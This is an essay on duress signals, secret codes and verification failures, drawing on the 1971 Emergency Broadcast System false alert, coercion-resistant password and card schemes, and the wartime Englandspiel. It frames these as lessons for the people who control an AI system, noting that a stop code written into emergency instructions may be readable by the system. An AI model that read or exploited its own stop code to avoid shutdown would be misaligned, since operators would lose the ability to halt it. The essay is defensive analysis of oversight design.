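People who hold secret codes tend to give up secrecy when it slows them down. The wire room's staff wrote the code on a wall, and Strategic Air Command gave up secrecy as a matter of policy. Both safeguards still appeared to be in place, because the bank changed its code every day and the missile panel still had its code wheels. Operators who need to stop an AI system quickly will be tempted to put the stop code in their emergency instructions, where the system may be able to read it.

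### The false alert of February 20, 1971

The Emergency Broadcast System let the US government interrupt radio and television stations with a warning of attack. Stations received the alert by teletype and checked it against a list of daily code words in a sealed envelope. According to a television worker's account published by the Goethe-Institut, the list had two words for each date, one to start an alert and the other to end it. For February 20, 1971, the words were "hatefulness" and "impish".

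That Saturday morning, an operator at the National Warning Center in Colorado was due to send the weekly test. He had three punched tapes in front of him, one for the test and two for real emergencies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emergency Broadcast System*. At 9:33 Eastern time he sent one of the emergency tapes by mistake. According to *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack* (Daily Kos), 5,000 radio and 800 television stations received it. The message ordered them to stop normal programs immediately. The television worker opened the envelope with shaking hands and found that "hatefulness" was the correct code word.

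Some stations followed the instructions. Hoffbeck (2020) describes 18 minutes in which radio listeners in North Dakota feared a nuclear attack. Other stations ignored the order. According to the WTIC Alumni Site, staff at WTIC in Connecticut checked the alert, found that it was an error and kept their usual programs on the air.

The journalist Erin Blakemore writes that the warning center's employees then couldn't find the right code word to cancel their message, and six attempts failed. One cancellation, sent at 9:59, repeated "hatefulness", which on a station's list meant that an alert was starting. More than 40 minutes after the first message, the center sent a cancellation with "impish". Stations could have ended the alarm sooner by accepting weaker proof for a cancellation, but an enemy could then have silenced a real warning just as easily.

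The alert was a mistake, although the code was valid, the sender was genuine and the message arrived intact. Station staff couldn't detect the error from the code word, because the operator's emergency tape already contained it. Better evidence of a mistake was that the alert arrived at the time scheduled for the weekly test. Suppose an operator picks up the wrong tape once in 1,000 weekly tests, and an attack has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and is equally likely at any minute. In the minute scheduled for the test, a wrong tape is then more than 50,000 times as likely as an attack. But an enemy who knew the schedule could attack in that minute on purpose, so stations couldn't safely ignore every alert that arrived then. They needed another way to check, such as telephoning the warning center.

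Hoffbeck reports that investigators told the center to move the real warning tape from beside the test tape to a drawer five feet from the transmitter, so sending it would take a deliberate extra step. They didn't blame the code words. A similar precaution could help the engineer who controls an AI system, because she can prove her identity and give the correct phrase but still release the wrong version of the software. Asking her to confirm which version she means, rather than to repeat the phrase, would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

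Mistakes are harder to correct in a nuclear crisis. Von Hippel (2024) warns in *The Author Responds* of an "authorized but mistaken launch", in which the president believes a false report of incoming missiles and has less than ten minutes to decide. The president's card would be genuine, the sealed codes would match, and both officers in each crew could turn their keys as the rules require. Knight-Boyle notes that land-based missiles could fire within two minutes of the order, and that nobody can recall them.

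## How a duress signal is built

A duress signal has to let a bank recognize a forced order without the robber noticing. If Stanley Rifkin had threatened a clerk in the wire room instead of reading the day's code off the wall, the clerk would have telephoned the same order with the same code, and the bank would have paid just as promptly.

Sending a duress signal is harder than keeping a password secret, because the holder has to send it in front of the person who must not notice it. Clark and Hengartner, who call a duress code a "panic password", define it as covert communication over an observed channel. The coercer can watch the holder's fingers and the screen, may have read the alarm's manual, and can hurt the holder if he suspects a trick.

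### Forms of duress signal

A second alarm code, such as 9-5-3-2 in the office, is one common form. Payment systems can use a distress PIN in the same way. *Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier proposal for "distress cash", in which each user of an electronic cash system has two PINs. Either PIN completes the payment, but the distress PIN also alerts the authorities. In a cash-machine patent that Clark and Hengartner cite, the customer instead picks a word from a list shown by the machine. The customer normally picks one agreed word, and any other word on the list signals duress and limits how much the machine will pay out.

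Leaving something out can also be a signal. Allied radio operators in the Second World War, such as the Dutchman Lauwers, put deliberate errors in their messages so that a captured operator could signal duress by omitting them.

A spoken duress signal can be disguised as an ordinary request. Under the British "Ask for Angela" campaign, someone who feels unsafe in a bar can ask for a fictional employee named Angela, and trained staff will help them leave. Pharmacies run a similar scheme, "Ask for Ani" (Action Needed Immediately), for victims of domestic abuse. Neither phrase is secret, because the campaigns that publicize them reach abusers as well as victims.

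The engineer and her deputy could instead agree privately that a question about Thursday's lunch means someone is forcing her. Imanda and Rasmussen (2023) warn in *Ask for Alice* that an out-of-place code phrase can arouse suspicion even in someone who doesn't know the code. A question about lunch, for example, would seem out of place at three in the morning.

### What the coercer can do

Clark and Hengartner's 2008 analysis makes four assumptions about the coercer.

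- **Public design:** He knows how the system works, though not which codes the holder has chosen.
- **Observation:** He can see the code before the system encrypts it, or force the holder to reveal it and type it himself.
- **Repeated coercion:** He can make her log in several times, with a different code each time, unless the system prevents it.
- **Forced random choice:** He can make her write down her codes and then pick one at random, so she no longer controls which code the system receives.

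A coercer couldn't make the holder reveal a secret that she can use but can't describe. *Chill-Pass* (2016) points out that he could still force her to log in.

A duress code that works against one coercer may fail against another, so Clark and Hengartner also describe each situation by four parameters, including how long the coercer can stay. A mugger at a cash machine has to leave within minutes, while an employer or a violent partner can watch someone for months.

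Duress codes also differ in whether the verifier responds secretly, visibly or both. A server that opens decoy files, for example, responds visibly by changing what it shows.

The design also depends on the coercer's goal. A burglar wants no silent alarm at all. If an employee enters the duress code before the real one, the burglar has failed because the police are already on their way. Someone who forces a voter to cast ballots online needs only one to count, however many false ones come before it.

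The remaining parameter is whether the holder wants to hide her real code or prove that she used it. A coerced voter wants to hide it, but a voter selling her vote wants to convince the buyer that she used it. If observers can't distinguish the real code from the duress code, a coercer can't tell when a voter has used the duress code, and a buyer can't be sure that the seller fulfilled the deal by using the real one.

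### Password schemes and their weaknesses

The simplest design, which Clark and Hengartner call 2P, gives the holder one regular password and one duress password. Office alarms use it. A burglar who watches an employee enter a working code cannot tell which of the two it was. If he makes the employee enter the other code as well, one of them is certain to raise the alarm.

The burglar does better by making the employee write down both codes and picking one at random, which gives him a 1 in 2 chance of avoiding the alarm. With one real code and *n* duress codes, his chance is 1/(*n* + 1), so four duress codes cut it to 20% and nine cut it to 10%. If the employee wrote down an invented code in place of the real one, the burglar would have the same 1/(*n* + 1) chance of picking it, and the panel would then reject it in front of him. Clark and Hengartner think even two codes would probably deter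 burglars, given the risk of arrest.

Two codes work less well at a cash machine. If the distress PIN makes the machine pay out marked banknotes, a robber who expects to escape before the police arrive can make the customer withdraw money twice, using a different PIN each time. One of the two bundles must be clean, and he can sort the notes later. With *n* distress PINs and one normal PIN, a robber who forces withdrawals with *k* different PINs has a *k*/(*n* + 1) chance of getting clean money. With four distress PINs, three withdrawals give him a 60% chance and five make it certain.

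Clark and Hengartner's remedy is 2P-lock, a version of the two-password scheme that adds a lockout. If the customer enters two different valid PINs within a set time, the bank locks the account for longer than the robber can safely stay. Only the change of PIN triggers the lock. If the distress PIN alone triggered it, the robber could threaten to punish the customer for any lock, forcing her to use her real PIN.

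The lockout stops the double withdrawal, but the robber can still choose a PIN at random. If he knows that the customer used the machine normally a few minutes ago, he also knows that the bank last received her real PIN, so any PIN that locks the account must be a distress PIN. A coercer who can stay for months can wait for the lockout to expire, or use it to stop someone from voting by making her lock herself out again and again.

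A persistent coercer will eventually exhaust any short list of duress codes. Clark and Hengartner therefore consider a scheme in which every password except the real one signals duress. The holder can keep inventing passwords for as long as the coercer demands them. If forced to write a list, the holder can leave out the real password, because no list could include every duress password.

Typing mistakes are a problem for a scheme that treats any other password as a duress signal. A voter who mistypes her real password sees the usual confirmation, but the server discards her ballot. She could reduce this risk by voting several times. If she mistypes once in 50 attempts, and her mistakes are independent, voting twice cuts the risk of losing her vote to 1 in 2,500. Repeated entry wouldn't help with an alarm, because a single mistake would bring the police.

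Clark and Hengartner report that some US government agencies treat a login as a duress signal only if the password is correct and the PIN is wrong. The system rejects a wrong password as an ordinary error, but a mistake in the PIN still raises a false alarm. A coerced user also has to reveal her real password, which leaves the coercer at most 10,000 combinations to try if the PIN has four digits.

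The proposed 5-Dictionary scheme uses five words from a standard dictionary as the real password. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and the system rejects everything else. A standard Unix dictionary has about 25,000 words, which gives 25,000⁵, or roughly 10²², ordered combinations. That is about 73 bits of entropy if the holder chooses the words at random.

The dictionary rule catches many typing mistakes. If the engineer's password contains "lantern" and she types "lantrrn", the system rejects it and she tries again. But if she hits a neighbouring key and types "cooper" instead of "copper", she signals duress without knowing it. Clark and Hengartner expected the rule to catch far more mistakes than the any-other-password scheme, but had not tested this expectation on real typing.

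They also wanted a rule that a frightened person could apply with confidence. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) quotes a message in which the security engineer Jon Callas says that people are most likely to make mistakes with duress codes when they are really under duress, partly because they have never practiced using them. Inventing five words is easier than recalling a code learned years ago, although a long pause might give the holder away.

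The five-word scheme resists repeated coercion and random choice, but like the reversed alarm code, it fails against a coercer who has already seen the real password. The coercer may also bypass the password by forcing the holder to answer the questions that reset it. For serious cases, Clark and Hengartner see no good solution except having people create and reset their passwords in person, somewhere free of coercion. A bank customer, for example, might have to visit a branch.

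### Decoy files and false votes

Even an unlimited supply of duress passwords isn't enough if the coercer can compare what they unlock. Suppose a company's server opens a file of fake credit-card numbers when an employee enters a duress password. The coercer demands a second password and sees different numbers. If the server has only one fake file, one of the two files must be real.

The company could prepare ten fake files and have the server choose one at random for each duress password. But if the coercer demands five different passwords and all five signal duress, there is about a 70% chance that at least one file will come up more than once. A file that opens with two different passwords has to be fake, because only one password opens the real file. The coercer can rule it out and keep demanding passwords. To prevent this, the server would need to invent a new, convincing file every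 time, and Clark and Hengartner leave the general problem unsolved.

Online voting is easier in this respect, because the server can show the same confirmation for every ballot. Many protocols give each voter a real credential and let her create fake ones, and the authorities later remove ballots cast with the fake ones from the count. Others instead let a coerced voter vote again after the coercer leaves, which doesn't help if he stays until the polls close.

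A 2024 protocol called Loki was meant to solve this last-minute problem without asking voters to store a secret credential. Each ballot contains a hidden list of which earlier ballots the voter cast freely, and it counts only if the list is right. A coerced voter gives the coercer a false list, and the server ignores the ballot cast with it. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) found that the coercer can guess the true list instead of asking for it, because voting patterns are predictable. This is especially true early in an election, when many people have not voted and their lists are empty.

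Qiao and colleagues proved that no protocol in a large class, which includes all the well-known designs, can prevent last-minute coercion unless voters and election authorities agree on secrets beforehand. Without such a secret, the coercer can obtain or guess everything the voter would use to identify herself, so the server cannot tell the coercer from the voter. For the same reason, the office alarm recognizes only a duress code that someone has activated in advance.

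Voters seem able to understand fake credentials. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) reports a study of 150 people in which 96% understood the idea and 90% successfully voted with their real credential. The 10% failure rate is a serious concern, because in an election it would mean that one voter in ten failed to cast a real vote. More than half of the participants who were introduced to fake credentials said they would use them in real life. A quarter of all participants had faced coercion themselves or knew someone who had.

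### Cards that change their own key

All these schemes rely on a frightened person to send the signal, but Håstad and colleagues designed one in which a device sends it. They considered a thief who steals a bank card and breaks into its chip to copy the secret key. Many secure chips erase their keys when they detect a break-in, which protects the account, but the thief can see that he has failed and gets away. A "funkspiel" card instead replaces the key with a false one and otherwise behaves normally. When the thief uses the false key to forge a card and tries to withdraw money, the bank can photograph him at the machine.

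The name Funkspiel, German for "radio game", comes from the wartime practice of capturing enemy transmitters and using them to send false messages. The thief may have recorded the card's earlier transactions, which would be a problem if the card used one fixed key. He could recalculate an old authentication code with the key he found in the chip, and a mismatch would show him that the key was false.

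Håstad and colleagues prevent this with key evolution, which changes the key after every transaction. The card and the bank start with the same secret, σ₁. For transaction *i*, the card works as follows.

1. It puts its current secret, σᵢ, through a pseudorandom generator, a calculation whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the input.
2. It splits the output into a new secret, σᵢ₊₁, and a key for this transaction only.
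3. It uses the transaction key to compute a short authentication code from the message, such as "withdraw $50", and the number *i*.
4. It erases σᵢ and keeps σᵢ₊₁ for next time.

The bank still has σ₁, so it can repeat the whole sequence and check any code. When the card detects a break-in, it overwrites its current secret with a random number. The thief can calculate forwards from that number but not backwards, so he can't recover the previous transaction's key to test whether the number fits his records.

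Håstad and colleagues define two properties that the card needs. One is stealth, which they test with a thought experiment. An attacker chooses as many messages as he likes, sees the card's codes for them, and then breaks in. The card flips a coin and swaps its secret only if the coin lands heads. The attacker inspects everything stored in the card and guesses whether it swapped the secret. The card has stealth if he can guess correctly only negligibly more than 50% of the time.

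Unforgeability means that after a swap, the attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a code that the bank will accept for a new message. A card can have stealth or unforgeability without the other. A card that erases its key is unforgeable but has no stealth. If the card doesn't respond to the break-in at all, it has perfect stealth, but the attacker can forge codes for any message.

The code can be very short. A 10-bit code has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible values. A forger with the false key produces an effectively random value, which matches the correct one 1 time in 1,024, so the bank detects him about 99.9% of the time. If he makes two withdrawals, the chance that both pass is about 1 in a million.

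Ten bits are enough because the forger doesn't know that he is guessing, and his first wrong code alerts the bank. An ordinary password would need far more, because an attacker could keep guessing until one worked. The scheme only works if the cash machine gives no sign that the code was wrong. The card also needs an ordinary signature over the whole message, or someone could trigger false alarms by corrupting codes on their way to the bank.

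A duress PIN alone does not give the protection that key evolution does. Suppose a customer's card computes its codes from her PIN and a fixed key. A thief who has broken into the card and has last month's records can test the PIN she gives him by using it to recalculate an old code. If she gave him the duress PIN, the result will not match the recorded code, and he can tell that the PIN is not her real one.

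To guard against such tests, Håstad and colleagues designed a card whose false secret is consistent with its past codes. The card and the bank share two keys and a long list of random bits, and each bit determines which key the card uses for one transaction. After a break-in, the card keeps the bits it has already used and replaces the rest with new random ones. The thief can reproduce every old code, but for each new transaction his card uses the right key only half the time. The chance that *d* forged codes all pass is 2⁻ᵈ, which is 1 in 8 for three codes and 1 in 1,024 for ten. The drawback of this design is that the bank may accept a forgery or two before it notices.

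### When the coercer can see the device

A victim of domestic abuse may never be able to use her phone in private. Imanda and Rasmussen's "Ask for Alice" design assumes that the coercer can see her screen, controls her network, and can read her decrypted web traffic. Only the keys inside her device remain secret. Sending the police an encrypted message would not help, because the coercer would see where it went.

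The victim visits an ordinary website that has joined the scheme, preferably one she uses often. Whenever a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the site a random 256-bit number as part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. To signal distress, her device replaces this number with an encrypted message of the same length. In Imanda and Rasmussen's example, the unencrypted message consists of 32 ones as a marker, a 32-bit number identifying the user, and a 63-bit tag that proves she sent it. Encryption turns these 127 bits into 256.

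The website tries to decrypt the number in every connection it receives. If it finds the marker, it forwards the user's number and tag to a trusted coordination center, which arranges help. The tag depends on a counter, so the website can't replay an old signal. The center then sends a confirmation, which the website hides in the page, perhaps as an advertisement the user recognizes.

An ordinary random number will decrypt to 32 ones about once in 4.3 billion connections. If a single server handled all of Google's searches, at 40,000 a second, a false marker would appear about every 30 hours. The center would almost certainly reject it, because the tag would be wrong.

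The disguise is flawed, however, because the encrypted message describes two points on an elliptic curve, and anyone can check whether a number could describe such points. A distress message always passes this check, while a random number passes about a quarter of the time. If the number fails, the coercer can be sure it contains no signal. If it passes, a suspicion of 1% should rise to about 4%. Imanda and Rasmussen acknowledge the difference but conclude that it gives the coercer only a negligible advantage, which can't be right for a single connection. The check is less informative when the signal is hidden among 100 connections, since about 25 of the others will pass too.

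A coercer who controls the network could also block every connection whose number passes the check. This would stop all distress signals but only a quarter of normal connections, and those failures might look like poor reception. Imanda and Rasmussen exclude blocking from their analysis. They considered encryption whose output looks completely random, but found that it wouldn't fit in 256 bits without weakening security.

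The victim also has to install the software and register while the coercer is away, so she has to recognize the danger in advance. When she needs help, she has to trigger the signal before the website opens, perhaps with a keyboard shortcut. Imanda and Rasmussen leave the design of that action to future work, although it may be the hardest part when the coercer is watching her hands.

### Duress codes on phones

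*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) reports a survey of 281 people on where duress passwords would be useful. Respondents favored critical institutions, where a successful attack could have serious consequences, and personal accounts such as banking. Their answers do not show whether they could send a silent call for help while someone threatened them.

Some phone software uses duress codes to destroy data. GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, lets the owner set a second PIN that wipes the phone. According to Android Authority, this PIN works wherever a PIN is required, and erases the encryption keys and the eSIM, which connects the phone to a mobile network. Android Authority praises the feature as subtle because the phone displays no message about the wipe.

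A recent court case suggests that the wipe is easy to notice. *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN* (Remillard, 2026) describes how customs officers at Atlanta's airport asked Tunick for his phone's passcode in January 2025. The government says he gave them a PIN, and when an officer entered it, the screen went blank and flashed several times before the phone appeared to restart. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying property to prevent its seizure. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) calls the case probably the first of its kind in the United States. Tunick is fighting the charge, and his lawyers argue that the officers had no right to seize the phone. GrapheneOS's developers say the feature is lawful (TechSpot, *GrapheneOS says its data-wiping "duress" password is perfectly legal*, 2026).

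A wipe protects the data even if the coercer notices it, because he can't undo it. But the owner is still in front of him and has visibly disobeyed. For someone facing a violent robber, a noticeable wipe could be worse than having no duress code.

The phone is also a weak place to check a duress code. GrapheneOS explains that its operating system checks the duress PIN without help from the secure element, a separate chip that protects the phone's secrets. An attacker who has taken control of the operating system can therefore try the duress PIN without triggering a wipe. *Duress*, an Android app that can send an alert or wipe the phone, doesn't work in safe mode, which disables added apps. An office burglar can't bypass the check in these ways, because the monitoring station that recognizes the duress code is somewhere else.

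*Security against Adversaries with Privileged Access* (Imanda, 2023) proposes a way for travelers to protect their data at a border without deceiving anyone. The traveler locks the data with one click before the search. She then can't read it herself until a trusted third party is satisfied that she is free and helps her unlock it, so she can truthfully tell the officer that she has no code to give.

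Decoy files are harder to notice than a wipe, but a coercer who knows what the device should contain can test for them. In *Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt*, a Massachusetts case about encrypted computers, the court ordered the defendant to enter his password and expressly forbade a fake one. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia argue in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) that US courts can forbid a duress password only if the government can check which password the defendant used. Otherwise the government would have to rely on his honesty, which they consider incompatible with the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. If investigators already know the names of some files on the drive, they can demand that those files appear when he unlocks it. A robber who has seen the owner's banking app can make a similar demand, so a convincing decoy needs an account with money in it.

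## Why duress signals go unused, unheard or unanswered

A duress signal helps only if the holder sends it, the verifier notices it and someone then acts on it. During the Englandspiel ("England game"), a German deception in the Second World War, captured radio operators in the Netherlands sent signals that their captors didn't recognize. Staff in London noticed some of them, but London kept parachuting agents into German hands for more than a year.

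### Lauwers and the sixteenth letter

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was a British organization founded in 1940 to support sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. In November 1941 two of its Dutch agents, the radio operator Huub Lauwers and the saboteur Thijs Taconis, parachuted into the Netherlands. According to *England game*, TracesOfWar's history of the affair, an informer won Taconis's trust while German listening stations traced Lauwers's transmitter to The Hague. The Germans arrested Lauwers there on March 6, 1942, with three encoded messages in his possession.

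Hermann Giskes, who ran counter-espionage in the Netherlands for German military intelligence, wanted Lauwers to keep transmitting. SOE's instructors had prepared Lauwers for this by telling him that if the enemy caught him, he could save his life by working for them, as long as he left out his security check. The check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter of a message. In "weapons arrived safely", the sixteenth letter is the "a" in "safely", so if he were free he might send "weapons arrived sofely". If London received the word spelled correctly, it was supposed to conclude that he had been captured.

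A missing mistake leaves nothing suspicious in the message for a captor to find. But the Germans already knew that British agents used checks. According to the history site englandspiel.eu, another captured agent, Willem van der Reyden, had told them before Lauwers's arrest. Lauwers therefore had to give them a check, so he said his was to misspell "stop", the word that ends a sentence in a telegram, as "stip" or "step". He could then put these harmless mistakes in his messages and leave the sixteenth letter correct.

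The lie was risky because the Germans had the three messages he had encoded while free and could have searched them for the pattern he described.

*Het England Spiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) quotes the British Foreign Office's later explanation that every agent had a "bluff" check and a "true" check. Under interrogation, an agent could reveal the bluff check as if it were the true one, and it would then appear in every message. He was never to reveal the true check.

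### The warnings that reached London

Giskes wrote the messages and Lauwers transmitted them under guard. Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoir, describes Germans ready to jam the signal at the first misplaced dot or dash. Accounts differ on whether Lauwers's first transmission, in mid-March, still contained the check. According to TracesOfWar, he began with the three messages he had encoded before his arrest and first left out the check on March 19.

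MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was then receiving SOE's radio traffic. Its staff noticed the missing check and told SOE. All 17 messages Lauwers had sent before his capture had contained it. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, attributed the omission to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference, and kept in contact with Lauwers.

Interference was a weak explanation for a missing check in a readable message. A badly garbled telegram can make it impossible to tell whether the check is there, but if noise changes a deliberately wrong letter at random, it will produce the correct letter only about once in 25 times.

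Blizard postponed an agent's arrival but let a supply drop go ahead. Lauwers took the delay as a sign that London had understood him and was deceiving the Germans in turn. He became more confident when the supplies arrived without an expected transmitter. He had no way to find out that London had misread his signal. If SOE had agreed on a hidden confirmation with him, like the disguised advertisement in "Ask for Alice", its absence would have warned him.

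On the night of March 27, the agent Nol Baatsen landed near Steenwijk. The informer was waiting for him with the correct password, which SOE had supplied, and the Germans captured Baatsen immediately. Lauwers refused to transmit any more and resumed only after Giskes promised again that the Germans would not execute the captured agents.

Lauwers said after the war that he also tried plainer warnings. He replaced the signal for "no more messages" with "cau" and the usual three-letter signal for changing frequency with "ght", which together spell "caught". He sent the whole word a few times, followed by the sign for a mistake. In August he hid "worked with Jerry" among the meaningless letters that padded the beginning and end of each message.

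The Dutch historian Loe de Jong, as summarized by TracesOfWar, thought nobody reacted because of how London divided the work. Young radio operators wrote down the letters without understanding them, and other staff decoded the text. The decoders probably ignored frequency signals and padding, and left them out of the copies that went to the Dutch section. If so, no decision-maker saw the parts of the transmission where Lauwers put his plainest warnings.

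The British burned the telegrams after the war, so the evidence for these extra warnings is Lauwers's own word. The missing checks are better established, because Richard Dobson, who later headed the Dutch section, confirmed in 1945 that telegrams had arrived without them.

### "You ought to use your security checks"

The Germans arrested the radio operator Han Jordaan in May 1942. He gave them his code but held back his security check, and a German operator sent the first message in his name without the check. London replied by ordering Jordaan to teach another operator how to use security checks, and reminded him not to forget his own. Giskes now knew that Jordaan had hidden something, and Jordaan felt forced to reveal the check.

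*Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), an article on newly released SOE files, quotes a similar reply to one operator: "You ought to use your security checks." The article says this alerted the Germans to the existence of the checks. The Germans probably knew about them already from Van der Reyden. The greater harm was that London told them which prisoner was still withholding his check.

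A verifier should therefore never point out a missing signal over the channel that carried the message. If the deputy receives an order without the phrase he agreed on with the engineer and writes back "you forgot the phrase", he repeats London's mistake. He should answer normally and check on her through another channel.

Other prisoners sent the same warning. Gerard van Hemert, who landed in July 1942, withheld his check, and a German operator took over his radio. London marked his telegrams to show that the check was missing, but stayed in contact.

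The Dutch section judged messages mainly by what they reported, and Giskes could make the reports look true. London had ordered an attack on a radio station at Kootwijk that the Germans used to communicate with submarines. In August 1942 German troops staged one with blank ammunition, and Dutch newspapers reported that defenders had driven off the attackers. London decorated Taconis, who was in prison, for bravery. Giskes also had an old barge full of wrecked aircraft parts blown up in Rotterdam, and let some British airmen escape to Spain.

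Giskes found it harder to explain why no agents came home. SOE wanted George Jambroes, who was supposed to lead its secret army, to return and report. Giskes replied that Jambroes was indispensable and, when SOE insisted, that he had been killed in a gunfight. SOE replaced him with another agent, who was also a prisoner. When SOE asked for that agent to return, the Germans reported that he had died in France.

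Some agents gave up their checks under interrogation. The Germans let each new prisoner believe that he was the first SOE agent they had caught and that someone in London had betrayed him. They knew the names of his instructors and even the color of a classroom wall, mostly from earlier prisoners. Ben Ubbink revealed his check after five days because he wanted to live and thought London had already betrayed everything. A prisoner who believes the verifier is on the enemy's side has little reason to send it a signal.

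### Leo Marks and the missing mistakes

Leo Marks, the 22-year-old head of codes at SOE, found a different clue. Malcher's *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers* quotes his discovery that no message from the Netherlands had ever been indecipherable because of a coding mistake. Agents elsewhere encoded messages in a hurry, afraid that a detection team would find them, and sometimes made so many mistakes that London couldn't decode the result. Marks suspected that someone was encoding the Dutch messages in comfort.

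Suppose a free agent spoils 1 message in 10. The chance of receiving 50 messages in a row without a spoiled one is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. Some agents are more careful than others, so such a run from any one of them would be less unlikely than this. But Marks was looking at traffic from the whole country, and it's unlikely that every Dutch agent was so careful.

This clue was hard for Giskes to counter, because no prisoner could have told him about it. He knew that agents used security checks and could demand them, but he had no reason to imitate ordinary coding mistakes, because nobody had designed them as a signal.

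Marks then sent the Netherlands a message that only a trained codebreaker could read. A real agent would have asked London to repeat it, but no request came. Marks considered this conclusive, although an agent might have missed the message or given up on it. He also ended a message with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as German operators did. The operator replied "HH" at once, apparently out of habit, which is harder to explain if the operator was a real agent.

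Marks's superiors remained unconvinced after the test with the unreadable message, according to The Spectator (1998). Marks told the Los Angeles Times (*British Code Master of WWII Is Haunted by Successes, Failures*) that he felt guilty for not finding a way to persuade them and for not going directly to Churchill.

### Escape and the human cost

Dutch officials in London stopped providing agents at the end of May 1943, after none had returned. In June, London received a message that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. Becker and Becker report that SOE's investigation mainly questioned whether the source was reliable.

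Ubbink and another agent, Pieter Dourlein, escaped from a prison at Haaren that August by squeezing through the windows above their cell doors and climbing down a rope made from bed straps. Giskes immediately radioed London that the two had become German spies. They reached Switzerland in November and told Dutch officials that the whole network was in German hands. When they arrived in London in February 1944, the British arrested them and later held them in Brixton prison until June. Giskes's false message had given the British a reason to distrust the agents' warning, even when they delivered it in person.

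On April 1, 1944, Giskes ended the game with an unencrypted message to the heads of the Dutch section. He complained that they were trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help, after such a long and successful partnership.

Sources disagree on the number of victims. Becker and Becker count 51 Dutch SOE agents whom the Germans captured. Lashmar and Staerck say SOE sent 56 agents and eight survived, while Time gives 54 captured and 47 executed. Many died at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. Guards made them carry stones weighing more than 88 pounds with their bare hands, and 19 of a group of 47 died on the first day. The guards shot the rest. Jordaan died at Mauthausen in May 1945, aged 26. Lauwers lived until 2004.

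The Germans also used the captured radios to win the confidence of resistance groups. One informer had London broadcast an announcement on Dutch exile radio to convince them that he was genuine, which led to more than 150 arrests. De Jong put the total death toll at 130. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on flights to supply the imaginary army.

### Why the Dutch section ignored the warnings

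Some writers have argued that London understood the signals. Wolters (2003), in *Dossier Nordpol*, presents the Englandspiel as a British deception. As Becker and Becker summarize his theory, MI6 and the committee that ran British double agents sacrificed the Dutch agents to mislead Germany about Allied plans and keep its troops in the west. The Dutch section supposedly knew nothing about it. Lauwers himself always believed that London had been playing a game.

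Becker and Becker reply that no established fact supports the theory. TracesOfWar adds that the Allies had not yet chosen an invasion site in 1942 and would have gained nothing by continuing to send men and aircraft for so long. Secrecy and burned files make it impossible to rule out every version of the theory, but they aren't evidence for it.

The Foreign Office offered a more ordinary explanation in 1949, while a Dutch parliamentary inquiry investigated the affair. It said that many telegrams were too garbled to show whether a check was missing, that agents often forgot their instructions, and that SOE had learned elsewhere not to treat a missing check as decisive. It also admitted that people who run secret operations are reluctant to believe that their agent has been caught. Becker and Becker show that officials wanted to release as few embarrassing facts as possible, so their emphasis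 on bad radio conditions and forgetful agents deserves some suspicion. Lauwers had told the inquiry that his instructors put great weight on the checks.

MI6's behavior is the best evidence against blaming the radios. When Van der Reyden left out his check early in 1942, MI6 broke off contact. In October the Germans tried to use the radio of another MI6 agent, Peter Niermeyer, but their first message lacked his check and MI6 broke off contact again. MI6 was listening to the same country as SOE, and its agents faced the same captors, but it acted on a single missing check. A rule this strict will sometimes cut off an agent who hasn't been captured and has only forgotten his check.

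SOE investigated missing checks one at a time and did not look for a pattern. Suppose the Germans have captured a quarter of all operators, a captured operator leaves out his check 90% of the time, and a free operator's check is missing 10% of the time. These invented figures illustrate how much SOE could have learned by counting missing checks.

| Messages in a row without the check | Chance that the operator is a prisoner |
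|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 99.6% |

The table assumes that a free operator's omissions are independent. A faulty transmitter could hide several checks in a row, but Lauwers's record of 17 correct messages made that unlikely in his case.

Incompetence explains part of the failure. SOE had grown fast, its staff had little training, and they often failed to mark telegrams as checked for identity, as the rules required. The Dutch colonel who helped plan the operations saw only summaries, which left out the checks. But Van der Mandele points out that the Dutch section wasn't the only part of SOE to miss signs of captured radios, and suggests that psychologists would speak of "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity. In France, a similar German deception lasted ten months, and captured agents there often left out their checks too.

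The Dutch section also had strong motives to believe good news. Becker and Becker describe an organization under great pressure to produce results, whose rivals twice threatened its existence. If Blizard had accepted that Lauwers was a prisoner, he would have had to write off his first working network. His successor would later have had to write off an army that, according to an SOE memo of May 1943, had 420 men ready for action. The section's own interests and the lack of a fixed rule seem to explain more of its failure than interference does. Lashmar and Staerck report that SOE's own review found serious doubts as early as July 1942, which the head of the section ignored. The review also criticized the failure to test suspicions.

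SOE later made a fresh start by dropping agents with no one to meet them. The Germans caught two of them too. According to The Independent's *Thursday Book*, London read their deliberate mistakes correctly this time, so the signal could work if the people receiving it were prepared to believe it.

### False alarms and the base rate

A missing check was strong evidence of capture in the Netherlands because the Germans caught so many operators. But people using alarms and cash machines are rarely under duress, so even infrequent mistakes can far outnumber the real signals.

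Consider a system with 10 million code entries a year. For illustration, suppose that:

- 1 entry in 100,000 takes place under real duress;
- 90% of victims send the signal;
- 1 ordinary entry in 1,000 triggers the duress code by mistake.

There are then 100 real cases, and 90 of the victims signal. Of the 9,999,900 ordinary entries, about 10,000 set off the code by accident. The monitoring station receives about 10,090 signals, of which 90 are real, or 0.9%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of victims who signal and *f* the rate of mistakes, the share of signals that are real is

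*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Training victims better would hardly help, because even if all 100 of them signaled, the share would rise only to 1%. Reducing mistakes makes far more difference.

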